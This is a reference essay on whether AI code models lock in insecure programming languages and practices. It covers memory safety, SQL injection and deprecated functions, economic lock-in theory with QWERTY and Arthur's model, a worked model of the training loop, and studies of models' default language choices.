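# Whether training-data prevalence locks in insecure programming languages and practices

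## The worry and the background it needs

AI models that write code learn from existing code. Some of it is decades old, and much of it contains habits that security specialists have spent years trying to eliminate. Training-data lock-in is the hypothesis that habits common in the training data will stay common because models keep reproducing them, even after the original reasons for them have gone. Economists use "lock-in" to mean that an inferior option persists because past adoption makes it not worthwhile for any user to switch alone. This strict sense matters because many bad habits persist for a while and then fade without being locked in.

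Developers have worried about a more general form of this for some time. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI tools, describes the fear in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* that models will steer programmers towards the tools most common in their training data, so that newer and better ones go unnoticed. He has come to doubt it. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a rich-get-richer effect in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, in which languages with a lot of public code get better help from AI, which attracts users. The trade site InfoQ (2026) adds that those users produce more training data, so the cycle repeats. Andrea Griffiths of the code-hosting company GitHub calls this a convenience loop in *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* and warns that such patterns are hard to reverse once they settle.

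These writers all discuss popularity, which matters for security only where the popular option is also the insecure one. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) makes that connection by listing both insecure output and feedback loops that affect the training of later systems among the risks of code models.

### A chain of five links

Spelled out, the worry runs as follows.

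1. An insecure practice is common in the training corpus, the body of text and code from which a model learns.
2. The model makes that practice its default, meaning what it writes or chooses when the request leaves the matter open.
3. Developers accept the default.
4. The new code enters the corpora from which later models learn.
5. Leaving the practice grows harder with each round.

Defaults matter so much here because users leave many technical choices open. Someone might ask for a page where customers can look up their orders without mentioning a programming language, a database library or how to build the query. As *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) points out, writing code often means choosing languages, libraries, services and APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another), and the model makes any of these choices that the user hasn't made.

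The chain fails if any link is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes eight in ten database queries unsafely, and that reviewers and automatic checks fix nine in ten of those. Only eight queries in a hundred are then unsafe in the finished software, so a later model trained on it learns from a much smaller share of unsafe queries than its predecessor did. Companies that train models can also reduce that share at the fourth link by filtering flawed code out of their training data.

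The first three links are enough to produce insecure software today, which is bad in itself, but they are not enough to produce lock-in. If a company could change its model's default next month and every developer could follow without expense or extra work, the practice would be easy to leave even though it was widespread. Lock-in needs the fifth link, which depends on increasing returns (an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it) and high switching costs (moving existing code, skills and tools to something else takes a lot of money or work).

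The first link also needs qualifying, because a common language is not necessarily an insecure one. Python and JavaScript are among the most common languages in the world, and both are memory-safe, meaning that their rules prevent most memory-access errors, a large source of security flaws. Of GitHub's ten leading languages for 2025 (TypeScript, Python, JavaScript, Java, C#, PHP, Shell, C++, HCL and Go), only C++ leaves correct memory access to the programmer. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise notes that most modern languages apart from C and C++ are already memory-safe. GitHub's ranking counts people who contribute code in a given month, so it gives little idea of how much old C remains in operating systems and network equipment. Still, Griffiths's convenience loop centres on TypeScript, a memory-safe variant of JavaScript, and the preference for Python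 that researchers report in models favours a language that is safer in this one respect.

People who worry about lock-in mean at least three things by "insecure practice": memory-unsafe languages, outdated library functions and vulnerable code patterns. These need to be considered separately, because evidence that would settle the question for one is of little use for the others.

### Memory-unsafe languages

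A running program stores its data side by side in numbered slots of memory. *What is memory safety and why does it matter?*, an explainer based on a blog post by Alex Gaynor, uses the example of an application that stores many people's to-do lists. If a list has ten items and the program tries to read an eleventh, a memory-safe language stops it with an error. In C or C++, the program may instead read whatever comes next in memory, which could be the first item on somebody else's list. Writing to the eleventh position is worse, because it changes the other person's data.

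The textbook case is the buffer overflow, where a program copies input into a space too small for it. In C it takes very little code:

```c
void save_name(char *input) {
    char name[24];          /* room for 24 bytes */
    strcpy(name, input);    /* copies everything, however long */
}
```

The function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the input. It never compares the length of the input with the size of `name`. The last byte of `name` has to hold the zero, so any input over 23 characters overflows into neighbouring memory. Often the program just crashes, but MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that an attacker who controls the input can often use the overflow to run their own code.

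A careful C programmer can avoid this, for instance with `strncpy`, which takes a maximum length. But if the input fills the space exactly, `strncpy` may leave off the closing zero, and the next function to read the string runs past the end. The programmer therefore has to be careful at every copy. Other mistakes are possible too, such as using memory after the program has given it back, an error called use-after-free.

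*Software Memory Safety* (2023), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), cites Microsoft's figure that memory errors accounted for 70 per cent of the company's vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which announces a joint guide with the NSA, describes memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for these errors.

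The protection has limits. Most memory-safe languages let programmers switch the rules off for a particular task (Rust allows this only in blocks the programmer has marked "unsafe"), and a Python program can call a library written in C, with all the risks of C. The NSA reasonably points out that such exceptions at least narrow down where a reviewer has to look.

Lock-in depends on who picks the language and when. A team that maintains a million lines of C chose the language long before it used AI tools, and a model asked to extend that program will write C because the new code has to fit the existing code. The model's default therefore affects the choice of language mainly in new projects. For existing projects, the fifth link matters most, and the relevant evidence is about the cost of moving to another language.

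### Outdated library functions

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They call functions from libraries, and the people who maintain a library sometimes decide that one of its functions was a mistake. They then deprecate it, which means they advise against using it and may later remove it. Python's standard library has a good small example in the function that returns the current time in UTC, the world's reference time:

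```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone

datetime.utcnow()             # deprecated since Python 3.12
datetime.now(timezone.utc)    # the replacement
```

Both lines give the same hour and minute, but the old one returns a "naive" value, which has no time zone attached. Willison (2023) notes that naive values cause all sorts of trouble later. Many of Python's own functions treat them as local time, so code running on a server in Tokyo can process a UTC time as Tokyo time and be nine hours off, with no error message.

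Calling the old function under a recent version of Python can produce a warning that names the replacement, as Manganiello (2024) shows in *Where's my time again?* The fix is usually one line, but it may not work on every version of Python. In *Fixes for datetime UTC warnings in Python*, Willison first tried a newer, shorter spelling of the replacement, but his tests failed on versions before Python 3.11, so he went back to the longer one above.

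Models struggle with outdated functions partly because of when the training examples were written. Examples from before the maintainers changed their advice were correct by the standards of their day, and they stay online afterwards. But maintainers can delete an outdated function, an option that doesn't exist for memory-unsafe languages. Code that calls the function then stops working and somebody has to fix it, so a long delay seems more likely here than permanent lock-in.

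A deprecated function is not necessarily a security flaw. Python's `utcnow`, for example, mostly causes wrong times. But some deprecated functions are security flaws, such as the C function `gets`, which reads input without limiting its length. MITRE describes it as inherently unsafe, and the C standard dropped it in 2011.

### Vulnerable patterns and the CWE catalogue

Some insecure code uses a memory-safe language and perfectly current functions. The flaw lies in how the programmer puts the pieces together. Database queries show this best. A program sends its database commands in a language called SQL, and it often has to include something that a user typed. Here are two ways to do that in Python:

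```python
# Joined strings: the input becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE author = '" + user +
           "' AND title = '" + title + "'")

# Parameterised: the command and the input travel separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM notes WHERE author = ? AND title = ?",
           (user, title))
```

The two versions behave alike for ordinary input. But if somebody types `x' OR 'a'='a` as the title, the quotation mark after the `x` closes the title early in the joined version, and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for notes where the author and title match *or* where the letter a equals the letter a. The last condition is always true, so the user gets everybody's notes. In the parameterised version, the database treats the whole string as a title, looks for a note with that name and finds none.

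This is SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89* describes several variants, including one in which the input deletes the table's contents. It also explains why filtering out suspicious characters is a poor fix. A filter that removes the quotation mark from a customer's name, such as O'Reilly, records the wrong name. Parameterised queries don't require programmers to guess which characters are dangerous. OpenSSF's *CWE-89*, part of the Open Source Security Foundation's guide to secure Python, cites a description of the attack from 1998, so programmers have had plenty of time to learn this.

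CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of types of weakness maintained by MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A "vulnerability class" is a recurring type of flaw like those on the list. Each type has a number, such as CWE-89, which identifies it but doesn't indicate how serious it is. A particular flaw that has been found in a particular product and published gets a CVE number instead, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. MITRE released version 5.0 of the list on 28 October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), with 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *CWE List Version 5.0*).

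Some classes of vulnerability have persisted for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* reports that SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, describes a CISA review of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In CISA's catalogue of these flaws, 41.5 per cent of entries belong to types that have appeared on MITRE's annual list nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types were already "unforgivable" by a standard that MITRE set out in 2007.

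That record makes the first link plausible for vulnerable patterns, because code with these flaws has been accumulating for decades. But the flaws lasted that long without AI, and CISA attributes their survival to the culture of software companies. So if an insecure pattern is still common in 2030, that alone will not be enough to conclude that models locked it in.

Researchers also have to measure this kind of default differently, because the joined query runs, returns the right rows and triggers no deprecation warning. They look for the flaw itself, either by attacking the finished program or by static analysis, which checks code without running it. They usually report a security pass rate, the share of test tasks in which the generated code lacks the flaw in question.

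### How a code model is made

The second link, from corpus to default, depends on how a model learns. Its developers first collect a corpus of public code, documentation, questions and answers from programming forums, and a great deal of ordinary text. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Training repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would give the actual next token a higher probability.

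Training tries to reduce the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose that in some context 70 per cent of the examples go on to join strings and the other 30 per cent use parameters. If the model gives joining a probability *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *q* is 0.7. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the proportions of the corpus. The calculation includes no extra penalty for predicting unsafe code, or for reproducing the outdated or buggy samples that, as *LLMLOOP* (2026) notes, training data may contain.

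The model's output can differ from those proportions. If the software that runs the model always picks the most likely continuation, an option chosen 70 per cent of the time in the corpus is chosen 100 per cent of the time in the output. Amplification means that a model chooses the majority option more often than that option appears in its training corpus. But the probabilities also depend on context, so a parameterised query is more likely if the file already contains many of them or the request mentions security.

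After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on selected examples, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or on automatic rewards, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. This stage, called post-training, can make the frequency of a pattern in the model's output very different from its frequency in the corpus. Whether the model's code becomes more secure depends on what is rewarded. For example, a test that checks only whether a query returns the right notes will pass both the joined query and the parameterised one.

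### What a coding agent adds

A model by itself returns text, which somebody has to paste in and try. A coding agent is a model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop. Gu and colleagues distinguish "vibe coding", where a person steers by prompting and no longer types every line, from "agentic coding", where the agent plans and carries out a whole task. *LLMLOOP* presents a simple form of the loop for Java, which sends problems reported by the compiler and other tools back to the model for another attempt.

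The loop helps with some of the three kinds of practice more than others. An agent that runs its code can see the warning about `utcnow` and fix the line. The joined query produces no warning, so the agent gets no signal to fix it unless somebody has added a security check to the loop. The buffer overflow falls in between because special compiler options can expose it, but only when a test supplies an input that is too long.

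Agents can also read documentation and the surrounding code as they work. Willison finds that this, along with testing what they have written, lets them cope well with tools too new or too private to appear in any corpus. He adds that some library projects now publish official "skills", packaged guidance for agents on using the library. If his experience is typical, a maintainer with a safer replacement need not wait for the next corpus before agents can use it. But he distinguishes between what an agent can use once a person has chosen it and what an agent recommends when nobody has. His good results concern tools he picked himself, so they do not directly address the second link, which concerns the choices people leave to the model.

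## What lock-in theory says and when it applies

Lock-in theory covers the fifth link in the chain, where a practice gets harder to leave with every round. In the 1980s the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David tried to explain how a market can settle on one technology for reasons that have little to do with its quality. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that markets rarely stay with an inferior technology if anybody could profit by correcting the mistake. Both sides argued mostly about typewriters and video recorders, but software can be checked for the same conditions.

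### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, imagined a market that people enter one at a time. Each newcomer picks technology A or technology B. Some of them, the R adopters, prefer A to begin with, while the S adopters prefer B, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be either. Both technologies also become more useful as more people adopt them. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a set of payoffs adapted from Arthur's, of which these are a part:

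| People already using that technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to an R adopter | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Value of B to an R adopter | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Value of A to an S adopter | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Value of B to an S adopter | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

If 40 people use each technology, an S adopter gets 14 from B and 12 from A, and so picks B. If 80 people use A and 40 use B, A is worth 16 to the same adopter and B is still worth 14, so the adopter has good reason to choose A despite liking B better.

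Each existing user adds 0.1 to a technology's value, and the difference in taste is worth 2, so a lead of more than 20 users outweighs taste. Once A has that lead, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets more than 20 users ahead.

Until one side reaches the tipping point, A's lead goes up by one whenever an R adopter arrives and down by one whenever an S adopter does, like a running tally of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this mathematically as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, limits that the walk can't come back from. The walk eventually reaches one of them, so one technology always wins. With these payoffs, that takes a little over 400 adopters on average. The winner depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive. If A is ten ahead through luck, it has about a three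 in four chance of taking the whole market, even though tastes are still evenly divided and neither technology is better.

Lock-in requires increasing returns. If existing users didn't affect people's choices, everyone would keep following their own taste and the market would split roughly in half. It would also split in half if popularity made a technology less attractive, because the leader would keep losing its appeal.

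The model also suggests why a small incentive may have no effect. Suppose A is 60 users ahead. An S adopter then gets 4 more from A than from B, and an R adopter gets 8 more. A subsidy of 3 for choosing B would not change any decisions, and a subsidy of 5 would win over only the S adopters. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already listed this inflexibility among the features of markets with increasing returns.

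In the example so far, people end up with a technology that half of them like less, but not an inferior one. To show how an inferior technology can win, Arthur used another set of payoffs, the same for everybody. A is worth 10 to its first adopters and gains 1 with every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and everyone after does the same because B never gets the users it would need to improve. If each person's payoff depends only on how many people adopted the technology before them, a hundred people who all choose A get a total of 1,450, compared with 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

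This second version is closer to the worry about insecure code, where almost everyone would agree on which option is better in the long run. But it applies only if each person considers only their own immediate benefit and nobody can get B started.

### QWERTY and its critics

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, uses the typewriter keyboard as his example. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington more or less finished the layout in 1873. The machine sold slowly at first, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

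Rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem, some by eliminating typebars. A few of these machines had a keyboard their makers called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters sufficient to spell over 70 per cent of English words. But between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's keyboard. He argues that three conditions then combined. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter and a typist trained on its layout are of little use without each other. The second is economies of scale, since each QWERTY machine an office bought made the layout more worth learning, and each typist who learned it made the machines more worth buying. The third is what he calls quasi-irreversible investment.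 Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

He compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the simple version, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The chance of adding a red ball therefore equals the share of red balls in the urn, and that share can settle anywhere. With strong enough increasing returns, the leading colour's chance of being added exceeds its share, and one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn. This difference matters a good deal for models trained on code.

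David also believed that QWERTY had won despite being the inferior keyboard. August Dvorak had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s supposedly showed that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days. But in *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

They retell their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), which criticizes the Navy study. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 typists who took extra QWERTY training gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Worse, Dvorak was the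 Navy's leading expert on this kind of study, and a later investigator, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong's own test, for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s, found the opposite. Ten typists who switched to a Dvorak keyboard needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, who improved faster.

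Puffert fairly summarizes what remains of the QWERTY argument. The dramatic claims for Dvorak have not held up, and Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that switching would cost more than it gained. But they never dealt with David's argument about who taught touch typing and on which machines, so his explanation of how QWERTY won may still be correct. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. QWERTY may well have won through early accidents without anyone losing very much.

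Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports a 2009 experiment in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complained that people use this term for three different situations.

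First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, someone might start parting their hair on the left, do so for life, and have no reason to regret it. Second-degree path dependence leads to an outcome that people regret, but they could not have known better when they chose, and changing course now would not be worth it. Third-degree path dependence leads to an inferior outcome that is remediable, meaning that people know, or knew when they chose, of a better option that is worth the effort of reaching, but don't take it.

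Only third-degree path dependence gives a clear case for intervention on grounds of lock-in, and Liebowitz and Margolis set a high standard for it. The gain from switching has to exceed the total cost, including the cost of coordinating everyone and administering the policy. They doubted that anyone had documented a real case.

They also argued that Arthur's second set of payoffs leaves out what people would do about such a situation. If somebody owns technology B and knows that it will be better once enough people use it, they can sell it below cost to the first customers and make the money back later. B's greater total value gives its owner more to spend on this than A's owner has. (Their own figure for that total is 2,090, but ten groups of ten adopters add up to 1,750. The argument works with either number.)

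Arthur's assumption that technologies have no sponsor fits the parameterised query rather well, because nobody owns it and so nobody can give it away at a loss now in order to charge for it later. But a company that trains a coding model can change what millions of users get by default, which is more influence than any typewriter manufacturer had. It will use that influence to promote secure code if customers reward it for doing so, or if it cares about security for other reasons.

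The three degrees also separate cases that look alike. A company might have written a large program in C in 1990 because no memory-safe language was fast enough for the job. If rewriting it would cost more than the flaws do, the company is in a second-degree situation, and forcing it to rewrite would make things worse. In contrast, a new web application might build its database queries by joining strings, although the secure method has been well known for years and takes about as much typing. If developers keep getting the insecure method only because a model learned it from old code, that looks like a third-degree case.

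Yet the easier a remedy is, the harder it is to explain why nobody has applied it. Liebowitz and Margolis's account of video recorders suggests that people may not see the benefit. Sony's Betamax reached the market first and had the United States almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS overtook it within months of going on sale there, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to the longer recording time of VHS tapes, which customers could easily notice. By contrast, customers can't see whether software is free of SQL injection flaws, and developers usually can't either.

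There may be good reasons to intervene even without lock-in. The people whose personal data leak are seldom the developers who wrote the insecure query, so developers bear only part of the harm from their mistakes. This harm to others would justify some kind of policy as much for a new practice as for one thirty years old, regardless of how difficult the practice is to leave.

Britain's coal wagons may be the nearest thing to a proven third-degree case. Puffert, citing research by Peter Scott, reports that the railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although replacing them and the associated infrastructure would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came after the government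 nationalised the railways and the mines. Puffert isn't sure that the case qualifies, because Scott did not work out whether the savings justified the cost of changing the institutions.

Software has this problem too when many organisations depend on one another's code, but it is more serious for some insecure practices than for others. A programmer who extends a C program has to fit the new code to the existing code, much as a railway has to fit a new wheel to its existing track. A query built by joining strings can usually be replaced without changing the rest of the program, and so can many calls to outdated functions. David's conditions therefore describe memory-unsafe languages much better than they describe the other two kinds of insecure practice, whose persistence needs another explanation.

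### Why programmers adopt a language

Programming languages have increasing returns. *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption* (Meyerovich and Rabkin, 2013) draws on more than 200,000 open-source projects on the hosting site SourceForge and several surveys of programmers. In one survey, 1,679 people rated how much each of fourteen factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project. Open-source libraries ranked first, and more than 60 per cent of respondents gave them medium or strong importance. The next four factors all concerned existing code or the experience of the programmer or team. Safety and correctness, counted as one factor, ranked tenth.

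Most of the leading factors in language choice get stronger as more people use a language. More users write more libraries and more code that somebody has to extend, and they make it more likely that a new colleague already knows the language. On SourceForge, a simple rule based on a language's popularity and the developer's previous language predicted over 75 per cent of choices.

Programmers may give safety a low rating without being indifferent to it. Meyerovich and Rabkin pointed out in an earlier paper, *Socio-PLT*, that many language features have benefits that programmers cannot directly or immediately observe, and so may not find compelling. This is the video recorder problem again, and it is more serious for security than for most things because the benefit of good security is largely that harmful events don't happen.

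But programmers are not much like the typists in David's story. About 21 per cent of respondents had learned the main language of their latest project while working on it. Respondents reported knowing six languages well on average, and older programmers knew about as many as younger ones. Meyerovich and Rabkin conclude that programmers keep learning languages and forgetting others throughout their careers. If so, existing skills tie programmers to a language much less than they tied typists to QWERTY, and most of the cost of switching probably lies in existing code and libraries.

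These are correlations, and the respondents were volunteers, many of them enthusiasts who read technology sites. The data also predate the current generation of coding tools. Gu and colleagues draw on Meyerovich and Rabkin for their rich-get-richer argument, but they leave open how much of popular languages' advantage comes from AI and how much those languages had anyway. Either way, better AI help would be another advantage that grows with adoption, alongside libraries and existing code.

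### A worked model of the training loop

The calculation below helps show when a loop between AI models and code would produce lock-in. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It follows one insecure practice, such as the joined query, through successive rounds in which developers write new code and the next AI model learns from it.

- *s* is the insecure share of new code in the current round.
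- *a* is the share of new code that developers write at the AI model's defaults.
- *h* is the insecure share of the rest, where people make the choice themselves.
- *k* is the strength of amplification.

The insecure share in the next round, *s*′, is then

```
s' = (1 − a)·h + a·f(s)

f(s) = s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k)
```

The function *f* converts the share of insecure code in the AI model's training data into the share in its output. If *k* is 1, the two shares are equal, so a practice found in 70 per cent of the training examples appears in 70 per cent of the output. If *k* is 3, 70 per cent becomes 93 per cent, and 30 per cent becomes 7 per cent. As *k* increases, the AI model comes closer to always producing the more common option, so amplification can favour either secure or insecure code.

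Now suppose that 70 per cent of today's code is insecure, but that people left to themselves have improved and would write only 30 per cent of it insecurely (*h* = 0.3). With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.9, the next share is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.66. Repeating the calculation, and doing the same for two cases with *k* = 3, gives these results:

| Round | *k* = 1, *a* = 0.9 | *k* = 3, *a* = 0.5 | *k* = 3, *a* = 0.9 |
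|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.93 |

With faithful copying (*k* = 1), the insecure share always returns to 0.3 as long as people write some of the code themselves. Subtracting *h* from both sides of the equation gives *s*′ − *h* = *a*(*s* − *h*), so each round leaves a fraction *a* of the remaining gap. At *a* = 0.9, the gap halves in about seven rounds. If a round takes a year, old habits could persist for many years, and the flaws would harm many people in the meantime. But this is a delay rather than lock-in, because people's better choices still determine where the share ends up.

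Amplification doesn't necessarily raise the insecure share. With *k* = 3 and *a* = 0.5, half of all code still comes from people's own choices, which is enough to lower the insecure share until most code is secure. The AI model then amplifies that secure majority. The only resting point, a share that stays the same from one round to the next, is near 0.15, which is lower than the insecure share people would produce alone.

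With *k* = 3 and *a* = 0.9, the insecure share of code settles near 3 per cent if it starts below about 51 per cent, and near 93 per cent if it starts above that. A small difference in the starting share, such as 45 rather than 55 per cent, therefore decides the outcome, as it does in Arthur's model.

If people then stopped writing insecure code, *h* would drop to 0, but the upper resting point would fall only from about 0.93 to about 0.90. People choose for themselves in just a tenth of the code, so even perfect choices would hardly affect what the next AI model learns. Training programmers better would therefore be close to useless in this situation. Reducing reliance on the defaults would work, because with *k* = 3 and *h* = 0.3 the upper resting point disappears once *a* falls below about 0.62. Filtering enough flawed code out of the corpus to get below the dividing line would also work.

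In this model, lock-in thus needs both amplification and heavy reliance on defaults, though more of one can partly make up for less of the other. At *a* = 0.9, a *k* of only 1.3, which turns 70 per cent into 75, is enough to create an upper resting point near 0.82. This lock-in is easier to escape, because cutting *h* to 0 removes that resting point. The real value of *k* has to be measured, and it may well differ between choosing a language and choosing a query.

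The model leaves out several things that matter, including the old code that stays in the corpus. An AI model learns from this accumulated code as well as from the latest round. Including it would slow every change in the table, for better or worse, without moving the resting points. Decades of insecure examples would also count towards the starting share.

Deliberate post-training is a bigger omission, because *f* makes the AI model's output depend only on the mix it learned from. A developer could break the loop at the second link, whatever the corpus contained, by rewarding parameterised queries heavily enough.

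Finally, the model leaves out switching costs because it treats all code in each round as new. That is reasonable for a database query in a new application but wrong for a million lines of existing C, which can stay insecure long after every new project has switched to a safer language. If AI tools make translating old code cheaper, some programs that are now too expensive to rewrite may become worth rewriting.

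## How training data sets a model's choice of language and library

The worked model of the training loop used one function, *f*, to map a practice's share of the training corpus to its share of the output. In real code models, this mapping happens in several steps, and only some of them favour whatever is most common.

### From frequency to default

Suppose someone asks for a program that renames photos by date, without mentioning a language. Chat models usually put code in a marked block that opens with the name of the language, so a single token, such as "python" or "javascript", can determine the language of all the code that follows.

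The model's probability for each language or library name depends on how often that name followed similar text in the corpus. A short request in plain English looks more like a tutorial or a forum question than like the code in a bank's payment system. If tutorials mostly use Python, the model will mostly answer in Python, even if the corpus contains just as much Java.

The software that runs the model then draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature (*T*) changes these weights by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely option more likely. If one option has a probability of 70 per cent and the only other option has 30, the software picks the first 77 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 84 per cent at 0.5,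 and almost always near 0.

With two options, this is the same formula as *f*, with *k* equal to 1/*T*. A temperature of 0.7 gives a *k* of about 1.4. In the worked model, a *k* of 1.3 was enough for lock-in when developers left nine-tenths of the code to the defaults. The match is exact only if a single token determines the choice, but an ordinary temperature could supply some of the amplification that lock-in requires.

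Post-training can strengthen a model's default or reverse it, because it favours whichever option scores better, whereas a low temperature always favours the more common option. In a common version, developers maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the odds of one option against another by *e*^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference in their average reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. For example, if 30 per cent of the database queries in a corpus are parameterised, the odds are 3 to 7. If parameterised queries earn 3*β* more reward, their odds rise about twentyfold, and the model writes them roughly 90 per cent of the time.

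The surrounding code can override these influences, as it does when a model extends an existing C program. A direct instruction usually overrides them too, though less reliably when it asks for something unusual. *Beyond Correctness* (2024) found that most of the models it tested leaned towards particular coding styles and often had trouble following instructions to use styles less common in their training data.

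### The preference for Python

Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested which programming language a model chooses when the request doesn't name one. They took programming tasks from six standard collections, dropped any that named a language, and asked eight models for three answers to each. Depending on the model, Python appeared in the answers to 90 to 97 per cent of the tasks. The models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures describe systems several generations old.

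AixBench, a collection whose reference solutions are in Java, was the one exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54 per cent of the tasks and Python for 39 per cent, although none of the descriptions named a language. Presumably the descriptions resembled the way Java programmers write about their work closely enough to make the model more likely to choose Java.

Twist and colleagues then chose five kinds of project for which they considered Python a poor choice, mostly because it is slow. Each model wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Counting the language that each model used most often gives these results:

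| Project | Python | JavaScript | C or C++ | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server for many simultaneous users | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 (Go) |
| Graphical interface for several platforms | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 (Dart) |
| Low-latency trading platform | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Java) |
| Library for running tasks in parallel | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| System-level application | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All 40 combinations | 23 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

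Python led in 23 of the 40 combinations, or 58 per cent. None of the models used Rust even once.

Twist and colleagues describe these as tasks where both speed and memory safety are critical, and treat Python as the wrong choice on both counts. They are right about speed, but Python is memory-safe. A trading platform written in it may be too slow to be profitable, though it would still avoid the buffer overflows that a C++ version could have. The bottom row is more worrying because five of the eight models wrote the system-level application mainly in C or C++ (counting one tie between C and Python), and Rust, which was designed for this kind of work, didn't appear.

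The models usually recommended a different language from the one they wrote in. When Twist and colleagues asked them to list the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and project. A plausible reason is that a question about the best language resembles articles that compare languages, where Rust and C++ do well on speed, while a request for code resembles the tutorials and forum answers that contain code.

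It is tempting to put the Python default down to the amount of Python in the corpus, but the numbers don't quite work. The corpora of commercial models are secret. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, give figures for The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. With duplicates removed, it holds around 200 gigabytes of Python, about the same of Java, and only 12 gigabytes of Rust. If two languages have equal shares, *f* returns equal shares whatever the value of *k*. Amplification alone therefore cannot explain why models in the Twist study used Python for well over 90 per cent of tasks and Java for a few per cent. (Java programs tend to be wordy, so gigabytes overstate how many there are, but hardly by that much.)

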